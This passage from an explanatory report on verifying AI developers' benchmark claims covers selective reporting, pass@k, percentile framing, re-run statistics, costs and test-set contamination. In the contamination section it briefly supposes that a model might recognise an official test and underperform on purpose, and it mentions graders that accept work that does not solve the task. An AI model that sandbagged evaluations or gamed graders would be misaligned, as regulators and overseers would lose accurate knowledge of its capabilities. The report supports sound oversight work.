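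The choice of questions can therefore change a result even when a company reports every answer honestly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, but it scored 46.4 points lower on question families with pictures than on text-only ones. A company that dropped the picture questions could have reported about 77%. Newer questions can also be harder, or less familiar to the model from its training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version built from flaws found between June and August 2026. Some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the drop may not be due only to the model having seen the older flaws in training.

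The grader seems to matter less when questions have short, definite answers. Kelly and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models as the grader and had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers Gemini marked wrong. Claude flagged about 3% of these, or roughly 0.3% of all answers, as possibly correct or defensible. The review did not cover answers Gemini marked correct, so it does not show how many wrong answers Gemini accepted. Graders have more room to disagree about essays, designs and long reports.

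Finally, the company has to decide how to handle questions the model refuses to answer. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 63.0% on their strictest measure. Its score would be 67.4% if they counted refusals as correct. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two sets of scores for Fable 5 instead of choosing. OpenAI left Fable out of three science benchmarks because the model refused most of the questions. That seems reasonable, but rankings on those benchmarks then cover only the remaining models.

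### One try, several tries, every try

Suppose the company with the 500-question benchmark lets its model attempt each question ten times. The model gets 350 questions right every time, another 100 right seven times out of ten, and the last 50 right twice out of ten. On a single try, it averages 350 + 70 + 10 = 430 right, or 86%.

Developers also report success within k attempts, or pass@k. For a question with n recorded attempts, c of them correct, the formula is:

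pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer, so subtracting it from one gives the chance of at least one success. If the model got a question right twice in ten attempts, there are C(10, 4) = 210 ways to choose four attempts, and C(8, 4) = 70 of them contain only failures. The question's pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or about 67%, although its single-try rate is 20%. A question with seven correct attempts has only three failures, so every choice of four includes a correct answer and its pass@4 is 100%.

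With majority voting, by contrast, the developer grades only the model's most common answer to each question. That answer will be correct on the 100 questions the model usually gets right. On the 50 hard ones, it will be wrong if most of the model's wrong answers are the same, but it could sometimes be correct if they are scattered.

A stricter rule requires every attempt to succeed. Researchers write the chance of this over k attempts as pass^k and calculate it as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of correct answers out of n. With seven correct answers in ten, the chance that four attempts all succeed is C(7, 4) / C(10, 4) = 35/210, or about 17%.

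| Rule | 350 reliable questions | 100 middling questions | 50 hard questions | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four attempts correct | 350 | 16.7 | 0 | 73.3% |
| One attempt | 350 | 70 | 10 | 86.0% |
| Majority vote of ten, wrong answers agreeing | 350 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| At least one of four correct | 350 | 100 | 33.3 | 96.7% |

All four scores describe the same model and the same 5,000 answers. Which one is most useful depends on what the model is used for. Success within four attempts makes sense for software, where an automatic test can pick out the version that works, and for attacks, where an intruder may need to succeed only once. It overstates how reliable a model is for medical advice, because the patient cannot tell which of four answers is right. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model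 can work out what a program does without its source code.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, which was designed to measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times. On their strictest measure, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, for 16 successes in all. The top five models got 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict measure. Its score ranged from 63.0% when all 16 successes were required to 99.3% when only one was.

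The strict measure counts as failures both the questions a model always gets wrong and those it only sometimes gets right. Across all the models, each kind accounted for about half the shortfall. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given it about 70% on the strict measure. It scored 92.4% because it tended to fail the same few questions each time.

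The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had already failed, so the results should not be read as everyday failure rates. Most of the 18 models, however, came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions. There is also no equivalent figure for people, because nobody asked them to answer the same questions and their variants repeatedly. Each person answered an original question once, and 90.8% of those answers were correct.

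### Top of what?

"Top percentile" might refer to the percentage of questions a model answered correctly, its rank among models, or its position among human test-takers. The same result can look very different on each measure. Claude Opus 5.5's single-try accuracy of 91.2% on *Humanity's First Exam* put it 12th among 18 models and roughly level with the average person who answered the original questions.

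A percentage of correct answers requires only a stated set of questions, but a percentile rank also requires a comparison group. A company can improve its percentile rank by adding old or weak models to that group. No model can be in the top 1% of a group with fewer than 100 entries.

Comparisons with people are easy to misread. ARC Prize reported that Astra, with OpenAI's harness, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the game levels. This means that on almost every level Astra used fewer actions than half of the people who completed it, not that Astra ranked in the 96th percentile. The comparison excludes people who gave up, and OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

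When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The score was 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) found that a figure near the 90th percentile matched results from February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than test-takers in general.

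Martínez then estimated where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About the 90th percentile | – |
| July test-takers in Illinois | Below the 69th | About the 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| People who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last row is the most relevant for comparing it with practising lawyers, and there it ranks slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on essays. The estimates for first-time test-takers and for people who passed depend on statistical assumptions, which Martínez describes as conservative.

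He also questioned the score of 298. He reproduced the multiple-choice result but found several problems with how OpenAI had the essays graded. He also found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. So even a percentile with a clearly stated comparison group depends on the grader and the prompts.

### Choosing which result to publish

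A company can try several versions of a model and publish only the best result. The most detailed public evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let companies test unreleased models privately and withhold the scores of versions they did not release. The paper counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release and ten from Google.

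Every rating contains some luck, because it depends on which people happen to vote and what they ask. Choosing the highest of many ratings selects for luck as well as quality, so the winner's rating is too high on average. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One got 1,052 points and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

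LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would vanish as new votes came in. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it.

The overlap does not refute the researchers' argument, because the copies were equally good and a company that published only the higher rating would gain 17 points by chance. The operators have a stronger argument about new votes, which should correct a rating that started high by luck. But new votes would not remove the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's voters liked best from 27 candidates. The operators rightly regard that selection as a benefit, because it helps companies find their best model,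 but readers still need to know how many candidates there were.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the October 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that was tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes after its release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in the ratings. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed a company to choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for the test of a public model. The October version no longer mentions this.

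Singh and colleagues asked Arena to strictly limit private versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena adopted neither proposal. Companies may still test several versions, subject to the site's capacity, and receive the results privately.

Outsiders could detect the private tests on Arena, which they cannot do when a company runs a fixed benchmark on its own computers. Reporting the best of several effort levels is a milder form of the same selection, though OpenAI states that it does this.

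### A minimum disclosure list

The AI Office does not need an official test method to ask how a company got its score. If it can connect the score to an obligation under the Act, it could request all of the following today:

- the exact model version and date, the safeguards in force, and any other model that answered in its place
- the reasoning effort and the limits on time, turns and computing, with results for every effort level tested, including the customer default
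- the full prompts, the harness and the tools
- the number of attempts at each question, the rule for combining them, and the single-try score
- the benchmark version and the list of questions used, with reasons for any omissions
- the grader, its instructions and any known grading errors
- the number of refusals, cut-off answers and technical failures, and how the company counted them
- item-level results for each attempt
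- every run of the benchmark on this model and its unreleased variants, and the rule for choosing the published run
- the comparison group for any rank or percentile, and the source and test setup of every rival's score

Companies already publish some of this, often in a "system card", a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, lists the usual conditions for its coding scores: maximum effort, default sampling settings and an average of five trials, according to Digital Applied. Anthropic took competitors' figures from their own publications and did not re-run the tests. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records corrections made two days after publication. Some charts had named Mythos instead of Fable, and Fable's best result on one benchmark had come at high effort, not maximum, so anyone trying to reproduce that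 result from the original text would have used the wrong setting.

OpenAI discloses much of the list in the footnotes to its Astra launch post, including changes to the harness, the additional FrontierCode prompt, a reduced question set, one grader and the models it left out. It does not state how many runs produced each score. Its tables show only the best effort level, whereas Anthropic averages five trials at a stated level, so a score of 86% would not mean the same thing from both companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a dated changelog. Six days after publication, OpenAI updated the card to identify which of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, were built after training.

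A more recent card, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, includes a summary by the outside evaluator METR. METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September and identifies the model it tested as an early snapshot. A benchmark score should come with the same two details, which a company can provide with almost no effort. A full record of every run is more sensitive because it would show the results the company chose not to publish, so the AI Office would probably have to demand it.

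## Running the test again and comparing results

Once officials have a company's test setup, they can run the benchmark themselves and compare their score with the published 86%. The two scores will rarely match exactly, so officials have to work out whether chance could explain the gap and, if not, whether the company overstated its score or tested the model under different conditions.

### The steps of a re-run

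The tester starts by writing down the model version and the full test setup. They should also write down how they will compare the scores, because someone who picks a method after seeing the results can often find one that gives the answer they expected.

If the company has not disclosed its prompts, the tester has to guess them, even for a simple test like GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of developers, looked at four programs for running this test. The prompt wording differed in each, and the default temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are) ranged from 0 to 1.

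During the run, the tester has to distinguish technical failures from wrong answers. Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 290 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, ten problems still failed to go through after at least ten retries each, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model scored 38%, and connection errors may have lowered its score by up to three points. Anthropic found that scores on agent tasks depend on the computing resources of the machine the agent works on, since a brief spike in memory use can end a task that would otherwise have succeeded.

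The tester then grades the answers. If the company has handed over its recorded answers, the same grader should mark both sets. Suppose the company's grader gave its recorded answers 86% and the tester's grader gives them 83%. Three points of any gap between the company's score and the tester's then come from the grading rather than the model's behavior.

Before trusting a gap between their score and the developer's, testers should check their own setup. When CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it first reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond score to rule out errors in its configuration. Testers can also run the model twice with identical settings and compare the results, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. The true difference is zero, so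 a method that reports a significant difference more often than its significance level allows is faulty.

### How far a score moves by chance

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side is a 95% confidence interval: intervals built this way contain the true score about 95% of the time. For a model that scores 80%, the range depends on the length of the test:

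| Questions | 95% range around 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 198 | ±5.6 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points |

Halving the margin of error in a benchmark score takes four times as many questions. With only 50 questions, a tester could not reliably distinguish a model that scored 80% from one that scored 70%.

The formula also becomes unreliable near 100%. CAISI lists a score of 100% with an error of zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of 30 mathematics problems. But a model that solves 90% of such problems would have about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right in one pass.

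A benchmark score depends partly on chance, both in which questions are on the test and in how the model happens to answer them on a given run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the variances (squared standard errors) from these two sources add up, and that asking each question several times reduces only the second.

The model in the earlier example scored 86% on 500 questions but got only 350 of them right every time. A single pass has a 95% range of ±3.0 points. Averaging ten attempts at each question narrows this to ±2.3, and further attempts could never bring it below ±2.2.

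Repeating the test is much more useful for checking a claim, because the company and the tester use the same questions, so luck in choosing them cancels out. If both run this test once, their scores will be within about 3 points of each other 95% of the time. If both average ten attempts, their scores should agree to within about 0.9 points. A tester with a limited budget can therefore learn a lot by repeating the company's questions, though this will not show whether the questions were good.

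Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a model's answers more consistent. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score, so the tester would be measuring a version of the model that customers do not use.

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions give less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much scores within a group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

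*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. An official who relied on such a standard error would mistake noise for an overstated benchmark claim.

### A gap of seven questions

If a developer reports 182 correct answers out of 198 (91.9%) on a test the size of GPQA Diamond, and an official re-runs the test and gets 175 (88.4%), the gap is 3.5 points.

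If the official has only the two totals, each score has its own standard error: 1.94 points for the developer's and 2.28 for the re-run. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.94² + 2.28²) = 2.99 points

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 3.54 / 2.99, or about 1.2. The p-value is about 0.24. Because luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, the official has no grounds for a complaint.

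Now suppose the developer supplies its item-level results:

| | Right in the re-run | Wrong in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the developer's run | 174 | 8 |
| Wrong in the developer's run | 1 | 15 |

The two runs agree on 189 questions, so only the other nine can show which run did better. If only luck separated the runs, each of those nine would be equally likely to favour either run, like a coin toss. The chance of nine tosses splitting 8–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 20/512, so an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.04.

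Both calculations use the same totals. The first treats the runs as if each had used its own random set of 198 questions, so it allows for chance differences between question sets even though both runs used the same one. Without item-level results, the test would have needed about 540 questions for a gap of this size to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

Regulators should therefore request the result of every attempt at every question, with identifiers that let them match the questions to their own run. A company that has just run the test can export this file in minutes. The file should also include the recorded answers, so that officials can examine the eight questions. They might find that a length limit cut off all eight answers, or that the developer's grader marked them too generously.

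A p-value of 0.04 would justify those further questions but not an accusation, because an official who re-ran 25 honest scores would expect about one result that extreme by chance. The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of models compared. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tests six open models on the same 1,497 questions and argues that claims about their ranking need question-by-question pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

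Comparing the published score with a single re-run would also miss a modest form of selection. If the company ran the 500-question benchmark five times and published the best run, its score would be about 1.3 points too high on average. Two runs often differ by more than that even without selection, so officials would need the records of all five runs to detect it.

### What it takes to confirm a score

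"No significant difference" is a weak result, because a short enough test will give it to almost any company. Suppose a developer gets 46 of 50 questions right and the re-run gets 42. Compared as separate totals, the gap is 8 points and p is about 0.21, so the difference is not significant. But the data are compatible with anything from the developer understating its score by 3 points to overstating it by 19. (This is a 90% interval.)

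An equivalence test requires evidence that the scores are close. The tester sets a margin, say 3 points, as the largest difference that would not matter. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the scores and confirm the claimed score only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out an overstatement of more than 3 points and one to rule out an understatement of more than that.

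For the developer's 182 and the re-run's 175, the paired interval runs from about 1.1 to 6.0 points, so the re-run does not confirm the claim. If the re-run had instead scored 181, with four questions right only in the developer's run and three only in the re-run, the interval would be −1.7 to 2.7 and the claim would pass. If the official had only the totals of 182 and 181, the interval would be −4.1 to 5.1, and the official could not confirm the claim even though the scores differ by one question.

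The tester has to set the allowed margin between the claimed score and the retest score in advance, because otherwise anyone could widen it until the company passed. The right margin depends on what the score is for. A three-point difference may be tolerable when a company is describing a model that is plainly among the best, but too large when the model's exemption from the systemic-risk category depends on scoring five points below the leading models. The EU has published no margin for either purpose.

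### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an independent tester concerns OpenAI's o3. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it could score over 25% on FrontierMath with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a very large reasoning budget. No other model scored more than about 2% (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch, which had created FrontierMath, tested it and published a score of about 10% on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

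The gap is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch used 290. With sets of those sizes, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, and the gap is four times as large.

Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, suggested three possible reasons for the gap: a more powerful harness, more computing power, or the different set of problems. The different problems probably don't explain the whole gap. If the 290 problems included all of the earlier 180, a model that solved a quarter of the 180 would have scored at least 15.5% on the 290, even if it failed all the others.

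The models probably differed too. BusinessGhana reports that ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model that used less computing power. Computing power clearly affected the December version's score on those puzzles, which rose from 76% to 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limits. OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December that matched Epoch's result (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

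OpenAI's 25% was therefore probably a real result, and Chen did mention the unusual settings. But most people who repeated the number left out the settings, and it was a poor guide to what customers could buy in April. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had most of its problems and solutions. This raises a separate question about contamination.

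Repeating the comparison now would take some care because FrontierMath has changed. Epoch AI increased the amount of text a model may use tenfold in November 2025 and later corrected faulty problems. The current set has 338 problems, down from 350, according to Epoch.

### How developers' scores have held up since

Epoch later compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores of eight leading models from 2023 to 2025:

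| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The results are reassuring about large exaggerations, but the test would not have flagged gaps smaller than about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers published, six were higher than Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, a split at least that uneven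 would happen one time in eight. Developers may tend slightly to report favourable runs, or there may be no pattern.

CAISI's 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro found that how capable the model looked depended on which benchmarks were used, which is a larger problem than a wrong score. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's set, which included non-public tests, it was closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, but 44% on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, where Opus scored 60%.

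CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look weak. But it is still an agency of one government comparing its own country's models with a rival's. DeepSeek's scores could all be accurate and still give too favourable an impression, because the company chose which benchmarks to report. A regulator who re-ran only those benchmarks would confirm every score without discovering that the overall impression was too favourable.

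Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result for another Chinese model. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The 19-point gap is about three times its standard error.

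In the same assessment, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics questions, which calls for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. A tester who did not know about the prompt might have mistaken this difference in setup for exaggeration by Z.ai.

Harnesses can have a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Epoch found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and limits on length. When a re-run gives a lower score, the tester should therefore change one thing at a time, starting with the grader, then the prompt, then the harness and computing budget. If the developer's harness reproduces the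 original score, the developer reported a real result from a favourable setup. If nothing the developer can provide reproduces it, it becomes more likely that the developer overstated the result or tested a different version of the model.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much published scores can change before any outsider checks them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch post from the same afternoon. Astra's listed hallucination rate (how often it made things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that the changes were meant to give its best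 estimate of each model's performance.

That FrontierMath tier now has 43 problems, two of them public. The published percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of the other 41. Astra's score matches 40 correct answers, while Fable's matches 36, 32 and then 34 in successive copies of the page. Astra's lead was therefore only four, eight and then six problems. An exact test on the totals gives p-values of about 0.20, 0.01 and 0.06 respectively, so whether the lead was larger than chance would explain depended on which copy a reader had seen.

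The hallucination figure is harder to assess. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of test items, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a standard error. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its own benchmark. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 4.2%, because the questions and the definition of the rate differ. Both companies found a large improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

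Most developers do not test competing models under the same conditions as their own. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers re-ran the competing models under one setup in only eight of the reports, and they copied at least some of the competitors' scores from elsewhere in 22. Only eight reports included any third-party testing.

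### What a re-run costs

Artificial Analysis publishes what it spends on each model. In September 2026, the average task in its general index cost $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra at low effort cost $0.82. An average task in its separate index for coding agents cost $7.09 with Astra at maximum effort. At those prices, a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost:

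| Model and type of task | One attempt each | Eight attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, general tasks, low effort | $410 | $3,280 |
| Astra, general tasks, maximum effort | $1,630 | $13,040 |
| Fable 5.1, general tasks, maximum effort | $3,815 | $30,520 |
| Astra, coding-agent tasks, maximum effort | $3,545 | $28,360 |

Testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times, according to Epoch, so eight attempts is at the low end. Short multiple-choice questions should cost less than these averages, because the general index includes long agent tasks.

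Running a whole test suite costs more. According to The Decoder, a full run of the Artificial Analysis index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web reports that ARC Prize's runs of Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 with OpenAI's harness, which produced the higher score.

These sums are small for a regulator that has put €9 million out to tender. Using fewer questions, as in the Joint Research Centre's proposed 50-task subset, would save money but make the margin of error much wider. Staff time is probably a bigger constraint than money. Epoch says matching known scores through outside hosting services is laborious and costly, and blames errors at those services for many failed runs.

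If officials can't run a model themselves, the developer can run it and have someone else grade the results. For example, Epoch AI graded 16 FrontierMath runs that OpenAI had carried out with its ChatGPT Agent. This removes doubts about the grader, but the developer still controls the model, the setup and the choice of runs.

### Open tools and proposed standards

Officials could use existing testing software. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, sends questions to a model, runs agents with tools, grades the answers and logs each attempt. CAISI used it for its agent tests, and Epoch AI uses it for the benchmarks it runs itself. According to Miller, Inspect calculates the ordinary standard error correctly. The free library evalci implements paired and clustered methods for comparing models and reads the output of two other popular testing programs (*evalci*,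 2026).

A shared framework makes it easier for a company and a regulator to run the same test, but they still have to agree on the settings. Software versions also matter. Epoch, for example, gives FrontierMath a new version number whenever it upgrades Inspect.

The most detailed proposal for EU standards came before the AI Office had its enforcement powers. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggested a group of independent researchers to write and update rules for evaluations under the AI Act. It could sit within the scientific panel or the Advisory Forum, another expert body that the Act created. They proposed four criteria:

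- **Internal validity:** the result is true for the test as run and does not come from a flaw in the method. Rules could cover sample sizes, significance tests and evidence that the model had not trained on the questions.
- **External validity:** the result says something about behaviour outside the test. Testers would define the risk they are measuring, involve experts in the subject and make a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability.
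- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Developers would release these securely, with the random seeds (numbers that let software repeat the same random choices) and details of the hardware.
- **Portability:** other organisations can run the test on their own systems without rebuilding it. The paper names Inspect as a starting point.

A re-run mainly tests reproducibility, and portability determines how much the re-run costs. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field, so they want a standing group rather than fixed rules.

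RAND's later *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) sets out practices for designing, implementing, running and documenting evaluations, including benchmarks. It is written for outside testers, policymakers and providers of models with systemic risk. Neither document is binding. The 2024 paper calls for rules on sample size and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference) but does not set them. An official who re-ran a benchmark today would therefore have to choose the number of attempts and the margin, and defend both if the company objected.

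## Checking for leaked questions and gamed tests

Officials need separate checks for leaked questions and for graders that accept work that does not solve the task, because a re-run cannot reveal either problem. If questions leaked, the model will recall the answers in the official's run just as it did in the company's.

### How much a leak can add

A developer may collect test questions from public websites along with other training data. An AI agent with internet access may also find the answers during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) discusses as "search-time contamination". Finding a question in the training data does not show how much its presence raised the score.

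Singh (2026) directly measured how much seeing the answers raises scores, using 2,048 new programming tasks in *LeakScale*. Each task offered four possible values, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model and gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so for every task, one version had seen the answer and the other had not. Without the facts, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Seeing the facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points.

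These figures do not apply to ordinary benchmarks, because the training repeated each fact 32 times and general ability could not help with the tasks. They do suggest that no standard correction will work, since exposure helped Google's Gemma 4 31B more than three times as much as Mistral 7B on database tasks but helped Mistral more on Python tasks.

Testers have six main ways to look for a leak:

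| Method | What the tester needs | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| New parallel questions | Paid access | Lower score on the new questions |
| Reworded questions | Paid access | Lower score after rewording |
| Questions dated after training | Paid access and a reliable date for the model | Lower score on the newer questions |
| Marker strings | Paid access | The model can complete the marker |
| Statistical traces | Usually word probabilities, which the provider must supply | Unusual confidence about the benchmark's text |
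| Search of the training data | The data, which the provider must supply | Copies of the questions |

### New questions of the same kind

The tester can write new questions that resemble the public ones, keep them secret and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. Human writers produced 2,108 candidate problems without help from AI. The researchers dropped any problem that a second person answered differently. After further quality checks, they selected 1,205 problems whose answers were similar in size to GSM8k's and called the set GSM1k.

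They then checked whether the two sets were equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from the old set and 4.4 from the new one, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen GSM8k. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised answers.

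Suppose an official commissions 500 hidden questions to check the company that reported 86%, and its model gets 76% of them right. A leak could explain the ten-point gap, but the new questions may simply be harder, or the model might have recognised an official test and underperformed on purpose. To check the difficulty, the official tests two models released before the public questions were published, using both sets. These models cannot have trained on the public questions, so apart from luck, any gap in their scores must come from differences between the questions.

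| Model | Public set | Hidden set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 86% | 76% | 10 points |
| Older models, average | 50% | 44% | 6 points |

Subtracting one gap from the other leaves four points unexplained. But harder questions usually cost a strong model fewer points than an average one, because it still finds most of them easy. CAISI uses a formula that allows for this when it combines results from several benchmarks. A model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

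p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under this formula, a given increase in difficulty multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. If all the questions in a set are equally hard, the older models' odds fell from 50:50 to 44:56, which means they were multiplied by 0.79. The new model's odds on the public set were 86:14, or about 6.1. Multiplying by 0.79 gives 4.8, or a score of 83%. The model scored 76%, leaving about seven points unexplained. With 500 questions in each set, chance could easily account for a gap of four points, but less easily for seven.

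Zhang and colleagues used a similar control with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two of the few models trained only on data from before 2021, and found minimal differences between the sets. The control is harder to apply to today's benchmarks, because a model old enough not to have seen the questions may score close to zero on both sets even if one is much harder. Officials could instead compare how well people do on each set, but this costs more.

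*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording each model's results separately, including both scores, the difference between them and the uncertainty in each. An average over many models could hide a single model that had been exposed to the questions. The uncertainty matters because a small difference with a wide margin of error proves little.

### Reworded questions and new exams

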